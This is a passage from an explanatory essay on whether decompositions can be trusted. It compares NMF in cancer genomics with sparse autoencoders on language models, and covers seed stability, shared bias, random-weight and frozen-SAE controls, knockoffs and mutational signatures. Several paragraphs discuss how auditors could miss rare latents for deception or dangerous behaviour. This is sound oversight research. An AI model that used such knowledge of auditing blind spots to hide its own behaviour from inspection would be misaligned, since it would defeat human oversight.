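The two ALL samples that NMF grouped with AML show the opposite problem. Every run made the same assignment, so the consensus matrix showed no disagreement about them. Brunet and colleagues point out that most methods misclassify these samples and suggest that the original diagnoses may have been wrong. But *Impact of the Choice of Normalization Method on Molecular Cancer Class Discovery* reports that when the data were scaled differently, NMF put all 38 samples in the expected groups with both two and three components. This suggests the error came from how researchers had prepared the data. New random starts could not reveal it because every run used the same prepared data.

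The choice of error measure can have a similar effect. Brunet and colleagues tried two versions of NMF on samples of medulloblastoma, a childhood brain tumour, and only one found a known subtype. They used that version for all their analyses, a choice they could make because they already knew the subtype existed. An analyst without that knowledge might have used the other version, found stable groups and had no reason to suspect that a subtype was missing.

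Stability is also an unreliable guide to the number of components. John, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *M3C*, simulated samples that all came from a single group. The cophenetic correlation was highest for two components, which would have led an analyst to report two groups. When they reanalysed a breast cancer data set in which earlier researchers had used NMF to define seven subtypes, they found no significant evidence of any groups. (Their test used a different clustering algorithm, and a non-significant result does not prove that the subtypes are unreal.)

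One remedy is to compare the stability of the decomposition on real data with its stability on randomly permuted data. *Whole transcriptome profiling of patient-derived xenograft models*, a study of human tumours grown in mice, applied NMF separately to the human and mouse RNA. It tried two to 11 components, with 50 random starts each, on both the real and the permuted data. It then chose the number of components with the largest gap between real and permuted data in cophenetic correlation, a measure of stability across runs. This number was nine for the human RNA and five for the mouse RNA.

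### Matching components across runs

Assigning each sample to one component discards information when the sample is a mixture. Even a single cell can be a mixture, because its RNA reflects both its type and its current activity, such as dividing. *Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity* (Kotliar, Veres and colleagues, 2019) therefore compared the components themselves instead of the groups of samples.

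Consensus NMF runs NMF many times with the same number of components, K, and rescales each component to length one. It then measures each component's average distance to its nearest neighbours among the components from all runs. The number of neighbours is 30% of the number of runs, so with 200 runs it is 60. Components whose average distance is too large are removed as outliers. The method groups the remaining components into K clusters and takes the median value of each gene within each cluster. These medians form the consensus components. Finally, it keeps the consensus components fixed and estimates how much of each one every cell contains.

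To test whether consensus NMF improved accuracy, Kotliar and colleagues simulated 15,000 cells of 13 types. Some cells of four types also had an activity program, a set of genes that cells switch on for a particular task. Single runs of NMF often split a true program into several components or merged several programs into one. These mistakes varied from run to run, so the outlier filter could remove many of them. Consensus NMF recovered the true programs more often than single runs. It identified 61% of the activity program's genes when 5% of the genes it reported were wrong. Grouping the cells by their true types and activity identified 56%.

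Agreement was useful here because many of the errors varied from run to run. But when Kotliar and colleagues simulated realistic proportions, with some cell types making up less than 1% of the cells, consensus NMF missed some of the rare types. It could find them when the simulated cell types were more distinct. The filter could also remove a rare program. If only 40 of 200 runs find it, each of those 40 components has just 39 close neighbours, so the other 21 of its 60 nearest neighbours represent something else.

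Kotliar and colleagues warn against automatically choosing the number of components that gives the most stable solution. In their simulated data, that rule would have given the wrong number.

### How two methods can agree and both be wrong

A simple model shows how much a shared error can distort agreement. Let each method's estimate be the sum of the truth T, a bias B that all methods share, and noise N that is different for each method:

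estimate of method i = T + B + Nᵢ

Suppose T, B and the noise terms are independent, T and B each have a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.1. Each estimate then has a variance of 2.1, and any two estimates have T and B in common, so

correlation between two methods = 2 ÷ 2.1 = 0.95

correlation of each method with the truth = 1 ÷ √2.1 = 0.69

An analyst who saw only the agreement of 0.95 would think the methods were far more accurate than they are. Averaging more methods would hardly help, because it removes the noise but not the shared bias. Even averaging infinitely many methods would raise the correlation with the truth only to 0.71.

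If each method instead had its own independent bias of the same size, any two methods would have a correlation of only 0.48, but the average of 28 methods would have a correlation of 0.98 with the truth. Among equally accurate methods, those that agree less are more useful to combine. In the DREAM Challenge, combining 28 methods barely improved on the best one, as we would expect if the methods shared most of their errors. (Including weak methods in the average could also have limited the gain.)

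Disagreement between two estimates of the same quantity limits how accurate they can both be. If their correlation is r, the less accurate one has a correlation with the truth of at most √((1 + r) ÷ 2), which is 0.87 when r = 0.5. The same formula applies to the cosine similarity between two latents that are supposed to represent the same feature. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two estimates with a correlation of 0.95 could both be unrelated to the truth.

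SAEs trained from different random seeds share training data, design and objective, so they could easily share a bias. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that an SAE with too few active latents moves away from the correct features even when it starts from them. Different seeds could therefore all learn the same incorrect mixtures of features.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same latents twice?

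Early results on small SAEs were encouraging. For example, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported similar results from training runs with two different seeds. But in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found much less agreement among larger TopK SAEs.

"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compares two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. The paper matches their latents one-to-one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. It counts a latent as shared if both matchings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B,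 a larger model, only 30% were.

Training with more seeds slowly reduced the share of latents without a match. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an average SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in a second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words.

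In a case like this, the two latents probably represent different features. If a network has more features than an SAE has latents, two SAEs can learn different features and both be correct, much as the self-organizing map could group leukaemias by either of two real differences. Low agreement is therefore strong evidence that a single SAE is incomplete, but weaker evidence that its latents are wrong. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful decomposition rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

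Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They measured agreement as the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between two learned dictionaries. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M reached an MCC of about 0.80. For each SAE design, they tried several training settings and kept the one with the most agreement between seeds, so typical settings would probably score lower.

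The figures of 0.80 and 42% conflict less than they seem to. If half the pairs in two dictionaries have a similarity of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the average is 0.80, but only half the latents pass a threshold of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to match and used wider SAEs, which they found agree less.

The studies disagree about which design is most stable. Song and colleagues found TopK and a close relative the most stable, while Paulo and Belrose found more stability in the original design, which penalizes the sum of the amounts. Reconstruction quality may complicate the comparison. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also found the original design more stable on GPT-2, but that design explained less of the variance than TopK with a similar number of active latents.

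### Does agreement track the truth?

Song and colleagues used synthetic activations to compare agreement between seeds with recovery of the true features. With 80 true features and 160 latents, recovery was 0.95 but agreement was 0.77. Each feature had several good latents, and the matching between runs did not always pair the best ones. With 800 true features and 80 latents, recovery was 0.75 and agreement was 0.60. Agreement was lower than recovery in both cases, and Song and colleagues describe it as a practical lower bound on how well an SAE has recovered the true features.

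That conclusion is too strong for language models. The synthetic activations were sparse sums of independent random directions, and the SAE was given the correct number of active features, so there was little to cause every run to make the same mistake. A language model has features that often occur together, and nobody knows how many are active. Runs can then share mistakes, and the model of shared bias shows that this can make agreement much higher than accuracy.

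Agreement must also be compared with chance, because even random dictionaries agree to some extent. In Song and colleagues' smallest test, which had 16 features in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an MCC of 0.97, while SAEs of the original design scored 0.63. By a rough calculation, 16 random directions would score about 0.6, so the second result is barely better than chance. The score of 0.80 on Pythia-160M is much further above chance, since random dictionaries of that size in 768 dimensions would score about 0.15.

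*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes reporting every stability score next to the score of random dictionaries. In experiments with limited training, the SAEs' reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving while the similarity between their decoders was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training increased decoder similarity, but the latents' activity and effects took longer to agree.

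Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found the same delay in a small network trained on modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, while agreement between seeds continued to rise for more than 1,000. It levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random baseline. A common procedure for restarting inactive latents raised agreement to 0.888 after ten passes, but agreement then fell below the level of SAEs trained without the procedure. Liu calls the early agreement "phantom consistency" because it came from the shared training procedure, not from structure the SAEs had learned.

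An SAE can also perform well before its latents become reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with full versions trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on only 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the full version and was about as good at identifying concepts from a single latent. Yet only 2% of its latents closely matched latents in the full version, compared with 29% for an SAE trained on 50 million tokens.

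Ghosh and colleagues also proved that the latents of the two SAEs will eventually match as the amount of data grows if four conditions hold. The SAEs must have the same objective, the data must be representative, training must approach the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features. More data cannot guarantee the last condition, which is the identifiability problem again. Even if all four conditions hold, the SAEs will agree only on the features that best satisfy their objective, and these may differ from what the network represents.

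### What are the unstable latents?

To study the latents that fail to reappear, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a direction similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the others and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The unstable share fell with more training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

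Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Their automatically generated descriptions often mentioned parts of words, capital letters or punctuation, while stable latents more often represented phrases, grammatical constructions or broader meanings. To compare their importance, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of latents and measured both reconstruction and GPT-2's ability to predict the next token. They deleted four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for their lower activity, but deleting the unstable latents still did much less damage.

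In each SAE, the unstable latents were concentrated in a part of activation space with fewer effective dimensions than the part containing the stable latents. They occupied a similar region from seed to seed, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs find the same region but divide it differently. Similarly, two people could describe every point on a map using different pairs of compass directions, even if the pairs had no direction in common.

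Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on synthetic activations in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrestricted directions, and another 20 all lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds nearly always recovered the 80 features, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into a few dimensions can produce unstable latents, though the researchers acknowledge it doesn't prove that crowding causes every unstable latent in GPT-2. The shared region in GPT-2 was also far larger than a plane, with roughly 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768, so knowing that a feature lies in it does little to identify the feature.

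The best evidence that stability measures something real comes from SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on the activations of a GPT-2 with random weights. Almost none of the latents were stable, although some still received automatic descriptions with high scores. Checking stability can therefore reveal a failure that automatic descriptions miss. But this experiment could not reveal a bias that appears only in trained models, such as a tendency to fuse features that often occur together in text.

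### Would different methods agree?

Changing the seed tests only one of the choices behind a decomposition. Comparing methods with different assumptions would be a harder test, because such methods are less likely to produce the same errors. Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues all trained several SAE designs, but they measured stability between runs of the same design, so their results don't show whether different designs agree with each other.

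Biologists have made more comparisons between methods. Brunet and colleagues compared NMF with hierarchical clustering. The clustering separated the two leukaemias under only one of two rules for joining groups, and only when it used between about 1,800 and 3,200 genes. Kotliar and colleagues compared NMF with independent component analysis (ICA), which allows negative values and looks for components that are statistically independent. In their simulations, both could recover cell types and activity programs despite these different assumptions. Agreement between NMF and ICA would therefore be better evidence for a component than agreement between two runs of NMF. However, both methods model a cell as a sum of programs, so neither can directly represent a program that switches off another program's genes.

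A similar comparison for neural networks could use SAE designs with different known weaknesses. The Matryoshka design reduces feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one. If a Matryoshka SAE has a deception latent that responds to a group of texts, and the corresponding BatchTopK latent does not, absorption is a likely explanation, and a researcher could check those texts. Agreement would be less informative, since both designs learn from the same activations and assume that they are sparse sums of directions. If the network represents a feature as a curve, both could split it into similar sets of latents.

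### The cost of discarding unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues took the most stable latents from several SAEs, those that reappeared most consistently, and used them as the starting point for a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. This method would suit a researcher who wants a reproducible, general description of a model.

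An auditor may be looking for something rare, however, and rare latents are less stable. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the most frequently active latents averaged 0.96 similarity to the latents they were matched with in another run. The rarest, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, averaged 0.51. Keeping only stable latents would therefore remove many of those most likely to represent unusual behaviour.

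Gerasimov and colleagues found that deleting unstable latents had a small effect, but they averaged that effect over ordinary text, so the result does not show that discarding these latents is safe. If a latent is active on only one token in a million, deleting it could greatly change the model's output on that token and the average effect would still be almost zero. A latent for a dangerous behaviour that occurs only in unusual circumstances could look unimportant for the same reason.

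Unstable latents can be a reason to train more SAEs. If each training run has a one-in-five chance of learning a particular feature, one SAE will probably miss it, but nine SAEs have an 87% chance of learning it at least once. A rule that keeps only latents found in nearly every run would still discard it. Keeping every latent takes a lot of work, though. At the rate Paulo and Belrose found, nine SAEs with 32,768 latents each would contain about 100,000 latents that appear in only one of them, and many would represent trivial fragments of text.

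An auditor could reduce this work by using stability to decide how to check a latent, rather than whether to keep it. If a suspicious latent appears in only one SAE, the auditor could test whether a combination of latents in another SAE responds to the same texts. If one does, both SAEs contain the information but divide it differently, and the auditor should be cautious about treating the original latent as a single feature. If none does, the other SAE may have missed the property, so the auditor should not be reassured by finding nothing suspicious in that SAE.

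## Would the same evidence appear if nothing real had been found?

Agreement between runs, a convincing description, or an accurate probe is informative only if it would not have appeared when there was nothing to find. Negative controls test this. For example, a laboratory that tests blood for a virus also tests clean water. If the water tests positive, a positive result from the blood means little. Computational biologists create negative controls by shuffling data or picking genes at random.

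### Shuffled data

Gandolfi and Tramontano (2017), in *A computational approach for the functional classification of the epigenome*, used shuffled data to decide how many components to extract with NMF. They studied chemical marks on chromatin, the DNA and proteins packaged together in a cell's nucleus. These marks help control which genes are active, and they tend to occur in combinations. The data covered 13 marks and related signals across 833,738 stretches of DNA in human embryonic stem cells.

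For the control, they shuffled the values of each mark separately among the stretches. Suppose two marks occur in the same 100 stretches out of 1,000. After shuffling, each still occurs in 100 stretches, but they coincide in only about 10. Shuffling preserves the strength and frequency of every mark but removes the combinations.

Gandolfi and Tramontano tried 3 to 13 components, with 30 random starts each, and measured stability with the cophenetic correlation of Brunet and colleagues. They repeated the analysis 20 times on shuffled data to see how much stability arises by chance. They looked for the number of components at which stability in the real data began to exceed the shuffled average by more than four standard deviations. Stability rose at four components but soon fell again. It stayed above the threshold from seven components upwards, so they chose seven.

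The shuffled baseline alone doesn't determine the number of components. In the chromatin data, stability levelled off at about 0.99, while the shuffled value was lowest at 11 components. Choosing the number with the largest gap between the two, as in *Whole transcriptome profiling of patient-derived xenograft models*, would probably have given about 11.

Frigyesi and Höglund (2008), in *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization for the Analysis of Complex Gene Expression Data*, compared reconstruction errors, rather than stability, between real and shuffled data. In four of their five data sets, extra components reduced the error faster in the real data than in the shuffled data, up to a point. In the fifth, from 53 head and neck cancers, the two error curves were almost the same. Keeping only the most variable fifth of the genes did not help, so they dropped the data set. NMF would still have returned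 components for it, and without the control somebody might have interpreted them.

Shuffling is an easy control to beat because it destroys every relationship between genes, including those caused by laboratory equipment or by a process that affects the whole tissue. A stricter control would keep those effects and remove only what the researchers claim to have found.

### Random gene signatures

Cancer researchers often look for a signature, a set of genes whose activity marks some biological process. They find it in animals or cultured cells, show that it predicts how long patients survive, and conclude that the process matters in human cancer. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested this reasoning on data from 295 breast cancer patients. They began with three signatures that had no evident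 connection to cancer, and all three predicted survival. The signatures marked the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, the location of fibroblasts in the skin, and social defeat in mice.

They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. For every set, they split the patients at the median of the first principal component of its genes' expression and compared survival in the two halves. Of the published signatures, 28 were not significantly better than random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. More than 90% of the random sets with over 100 genes predicted survival at the 5% significance level.

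Cell division explains this. Dividing cells switch on thousands of genes, and patients with fast-growing breast tumours tend to have worse outcomes. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from 131 genes whose activity rises and falls with a standard marker of cell division in healthy tissues. In the tumours, 58% of measured genes correlated significantly with this index.

A large set of genes picks up such a signal even if each gene carries little of it. Suppose half of all genes have a correlation of 0.3 with cell division, the other half have none, and the rest of their variation is independent from gene to gene. The average of 100 randomly chosen genes would have a correlation of about 0.84 with cell division, because averaging cancels the independent variation and leaves the shared part.

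When Venet and colleagues adjusted every gene for the index, the signatures lost most of their power to predict survival. As a negative control, they shuffled the index among patients before adjusting, and the signatures still predicted survival. Removing known cell-division genes from a signature did not remove the cell-division signal, because so many other genes carry it. The signatures can still be useful to doctors, who need accurate predictions more than explanations. Venet and colleagues stress that they did not show that cell division drives the disease.

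*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that the three unrelated signatures had weak effects, with a death rate in one half of the patients 1.8 to 2.4 times that in the other. It also objects that Venet and colleagues tested these signatures on only one group of patients and accepted an association in either direction, whereas a biological theory predicts the direction. The point about direction is fair, since fixing it in advance would halve the number of chance successes. But Venet and colleagues did repeat the main comparison on a second group of patients. Depending on the group and the outcome, between 29% and 40% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random sets. Testing more patients would not solve the problem if cell division affects survival in every group.

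A later paper, *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer*, reports that published signatures are more significant than random ones if researchers use an empirical p-value, which compares a result with the results of many random trials. Most random signatures then fail. If the trials use random gene sets, most would be expected to fail, because only about 5% of random sets can pass at the 5% level. The paper would then be more an application of what Venet and colleagues recommended than a rebuttal.

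### Language models with random weights

This problem also arises with language models. Even an untrained network's activations carry information about the input word, so an SAE might find easily described latents in a network that has learned nothing.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized versions of each:

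- In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
- In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.
- A third was the original model before any training.
- The last was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time it occurred.

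One language model described 100 latents from each SAE. Each description's score measured how well a language model could use it to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated the latent. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped. Only the version with noise in place of embeddings scored near chance. On the smallest models, the randomized networks scored lower than the trained ones.

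The trained and randomized models did differ in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured by entropy. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of two bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if latents there represent more abstract properties. In the randomized models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. Latents in those models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, so they are easy to describe.

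We should expect a random network to preserve this kind of structure. If the input is a sparse sum x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix R gives Rx = (RD)z. The directions change, but the amounts z are as sparse as before. Real layers also include nonlinear steps, and in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that random layers could make their input look sparser.

Heap and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a random network still carries information about the text it reads, so an SAE that finds individual words in it may be describing it correctly. The randomized models are therefore a control for learned features, and the version with noise is closer to a control for any structure at all.

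Earlier studies also distinguished trained networks from random ones. Bricken and colleagues did so using description scores for a one-layer model, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that they also saw a larger gap between trained and random networks in small models. They add that, unlike particular words, useful chess concepts need not be rare, so chess data has less sparse structure for a random network to preserve.

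They conclude only that a high average description score cannot show that SAEs find anything in trained models beyond what they find in random ones, which is a narrower claim than the title suggests. SAEs may still find something more in trained models. The stability test of Gerasimov and colleagues fits this view, since it did distinguish a random GPT-2 from a trained one.

### Autoencoders with random parts

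A second kind of control keeps the trained network and randomizes the SAE. Before trying it, Korznikov and colleagues tested ordinary SAEs on synthetic activations built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct number of active ones.

When all the features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 true directions matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it fixes the number of active latents for every activation, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

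In a more realistic version, the most common feature was active in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. In this test, three designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones. TopK recovered 43% but explained about the same amount of variance. By a rough calculation, the most common 8% of features account for 55% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can reconstruct a great deal while missing nearly all the features. The failure may partly depend on how the researchers trained the SAEs, because Matryoshka did worst when they ran the same designs on *SynthSAEBench* but best in the benchmark's own tests.

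For real activations, they trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with three designs in which some part was random:

- With a frozen decoder, each latent keeps a random direction throughout training. The encoder can still learn when to activate it.
- With a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a random pattern in the activations. Training can adjust only its threshold and the direction it adds to the reconstruction.
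- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and may move, but its cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

Korznikov and colleagues report that these controls nearly matched trained SAEs on description accuracy (0.87 against 0.90), probing with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL's test of editing one attribute without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one. The averages over three training runs of BatchTopK SAEs, on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, show how each control did:

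| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen decoder is a weaker control than the other two because it can still learn much of each direction. A direction d with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start r can be written as

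d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u has length one and is perpendicular to r, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training is free to choose u. If u points along a real feature, the latent has a similarity of 0.6 to that feature. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given feature would have a similarity of only about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of a given feature's direction by luck. That is true of the starting directions, but a latent at 0.6 has still learned a lot.

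With a tighter limit, a minimum similarity of 0.95, the learned part of each direction can be at most 0.31, and the editing score fell only to 0.68. This is better evidence for the paper's argument, although 0.31 is still well above chance. When the directions could not move at all, the score was 0.55.

The frozen decoder has a different weakness as a control for probing. A probe ignores the latents' directions, as Chanin's shuffled decoder showed, and uses only their activations, which come from an encoder that is still trained. The frozen encoder, which produces random activation patterns, is the fairer comparison. It scored 0.64, and guessing gives 0.50, so it achieved roughly 60% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. That is a lot for an untrained encoder, and it probably reflects choosing the best latent from tens of thousands. On descriptions, however, the frozen encoder did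 much worse than the trained SAE, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

The editing scores for other layers and models also need careful interpretation, because RAVEL averages success at changing the chosen attribute with success at leaving others alone, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. On a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the controls between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet scored 0.49 on editing, compared with 0.53 for the trained version. All these scores are close to 0.5, which suggests that hardly any of the edits worked.

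Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons on each measure across both models. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. The other differences could be real but too small to detect with only three runs per design. "Nearly matched" reasonably describes the size of some gaps, but the trained SAEs usually did better.

### An empty decomposition or a weak metric?

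When a control scores as well as the decomposition being tested, either the decomposition contains nothing real or the metric does not distinguish real features from random ones. An auditor should discard the SAE in the first case and look for a better test in the second.

Suppose 95% of decompositions with real features pass some benchmark, and so do 90% of those without. An auditor who gives an SAE a 50% chance of containing real features should raise that to only about 51% after seeing it pass. Learning that random controls also pass removes the support the benchmark seemed to give, but it isn't evidence that the SAE has no real features.

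To decide between the two explanations, researchers need a measure that they know can detect real structure. Frigyesi and Höglund's error curves had distinguished four data sets from shuffled copies, so their failure to do so with the fifth probably came from the data, although the samples might have contained structure too faint for NMF to find. Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test is more direct, because they knew the true features and could see that the SAEs had missed them.

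A weak metric is the better explanation for most of the close scores on real activations. Trained SAEs consistently reconstruct more than frozen ones, and token entropy and stability both separate trained networks from random ones. So the trained SAEs have captured something the controls lack, though it might not be the network's true features. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict against SAEs. They advise anyone who proposes a new SAE design to train the three frozen versions alongside it and report the gap on each metric separately.

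### Do "reasoning features" respond to reasoning?

The controls so far test a whole decomposition. An auditor will more often need to test a claim about one latent. The control can then be a text that lacks the claimed property but shares surface features with texts that have it.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, January 2026) applied this idea to latents that supposedly represent reasoning. Researchers usually find these latents by comparing their activity on worked solutions and ordinary text. But worked solutions also contain more words such as "wait" and "therefore", so a latent that responds to those words would pass the comparison too.

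Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents with the largest differences in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. For each latent, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly and inserted a few into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became significantly more active, but this range includes shifts as small as a fifth of a standard deviation and counts the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. A more convincing result is that between 23% and 66% of the latents in the 14 main combinations shifted by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

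Ma and colleagues then tested up to 20 of the remaining latents from each main combination, 248 in all. A language model guessed what each latent responded to. In up to ten rounds, it wrote texts that contained no reasoning but might activate the latent, and reworded real reasoning to try to keep the latent from activating. Many latents responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of a textbook. They judged that none of the 248 was a genuine reasoning feature.

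Under this strict definition, a genuine feature has to respond to reasoning, ignore other text that uses the same phrases, and stay active when the wording changes. Even a good latent makes some errors, and ten rounds of deliberate searching are likely to find them. The result would mean more with a positive control that applied the same procedure to latents whose meaning was already well established. If those also failed, the standard would be too high to be informative.

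Ma and colleagues also give a reason to expect this failure. Suppose reasoning produces a fixed signal of size 3 for a typical word, and another signal of the same total size spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, or 0.3 in each. With λ = 2, the sparsity penalty subtracts 1 from every amount and sets anything smaller than 1 to zero. The word's signal survives at size 2, while the spread-out signal disappears. The model could therefore represent reasoning across many directions without any single latent for it, and Ma and colleagues accept that their tests do not rule this out. A complex behaviour such as deception might be just as hard to capture in one latent.

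### Limiting false discoveries

If 32,768 latents have nothing to do with sentiment, about 1,600 will still pass a test at the 5% level by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives every latent its own negative control.

A knockoff is an artificial variable that imitates a latent. It has the same relationships with the other latents as the original does, so that swapping the two would leave the overall statistical pattern unchanged. But the researcher generates it without looking at the labels, so it cannot contain any information about them beyond what the latents already provide. The procedure then has three steps:

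1. Fit one model that predicts the label from all the latents and all the knockoffs together.
2. Give each latent a score W, the size of its weight in the model minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
3. Select the latents with W of at least t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The last step works because an irrelevant latent is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many large positive scores are due to chance. On average over repeated analyses, at most 10% of the selected latents should be false discoveries, though any single analysis could have more.

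Enkhbayar applied the method to 4,096 film-review sentences and the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M. The method selected 129 latents, so at most 11 others could have had equally large negative scores. With 11, the ratio is (1 + 11) ÷ 129, or 9.3%, and one more would raise it above the 10% limit.

The guarantee depends on knowing the joint distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar approximated it with a multivariate Gaussian. SAE latents are never negative and many are zero on most texts, so the approximation is rough and the true rate of false discoveries could be higher than 10%.

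The test measures whether a latent adds information about sentiment beyond what the other latents provide. Failing it does not show that a latent is noise or a spurious correlation, which is how Enkhbayar describes the other 75%. A latent that perfectly detects the names of actors could fail, and so could one of two latents that both detect praise. The method may also have missed some relevant latents because their effects were too weak.

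Knockoffs protect against chance associations but not against the problem that Venet and colleagues found. If positive reviews in the data set happened to be longer, a latent that responded to length could pass, because its connection with the labels would be real. The method also needs more texts than latents, so Enkhbayar tested only 512 of the SAE's 32,768 latents. Choosing the most active ones left out most of the rare ones.

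## Have experiments confirmed components that were found without labels?

A component can pass every statistical control and still have the wrong explanation. An experiment can test the explanation by changing the supposed cause. Cancer researchers used NMF to find components in the DNA of tumours, then ran such experiments on a large scale to try to reproduce those components in the laboratory.

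### Patterns of mutation in tumours

A cancer cell carries mutations, or changes to its DNA, that it and its ancestor cells have accumulated since the fertilized egg. Most of them don't help the cancer grow, but they are a record of what damaged the DNA. Sunlight and tobacco smoke, for example, tend to cause different changes. The pattern that one such process leaves is called a mutational signature, and a tumour's mutations are usually a mixture of several signatures.

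To decompose the mixture, researchers count substitutions, in which one DNA letter replaces another. The twelve possible substitutions form six types because C pairs with G and A with T, so a change from C to T on one strand is also a change from G to A on the other. The letters before and after the mutation can each be any of four, which gives 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 classes. In the model X ≈ WH, each column of X holds one tumour's 96 counts, each column of W holds a signature, and H holds the number of mutations each process caused in each tumour.

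Alexandrov, Nik-Zainal and colleagues (2013), in *Deciphering Signatures of Mutational Processes Operative in Human Cancer*, described how to extract the signatures with NMF. Like Brunet and colleagues, they chose the number of components by how well repeated runs agreed, but they also resampled the mutations before each run and required a low reconstruction error. On 100 simulated genomes with ten known signatures, the procedure selected ten components, which matched the known signatures with an average cosine similarity above 0.98. Signatures that contributed less than 5% of the mutations were hard to find. In 21 real breast cancers, the procedure found four signatures where the group's earlier analysis had found five. The missing one had mostly merged with a similar signature.

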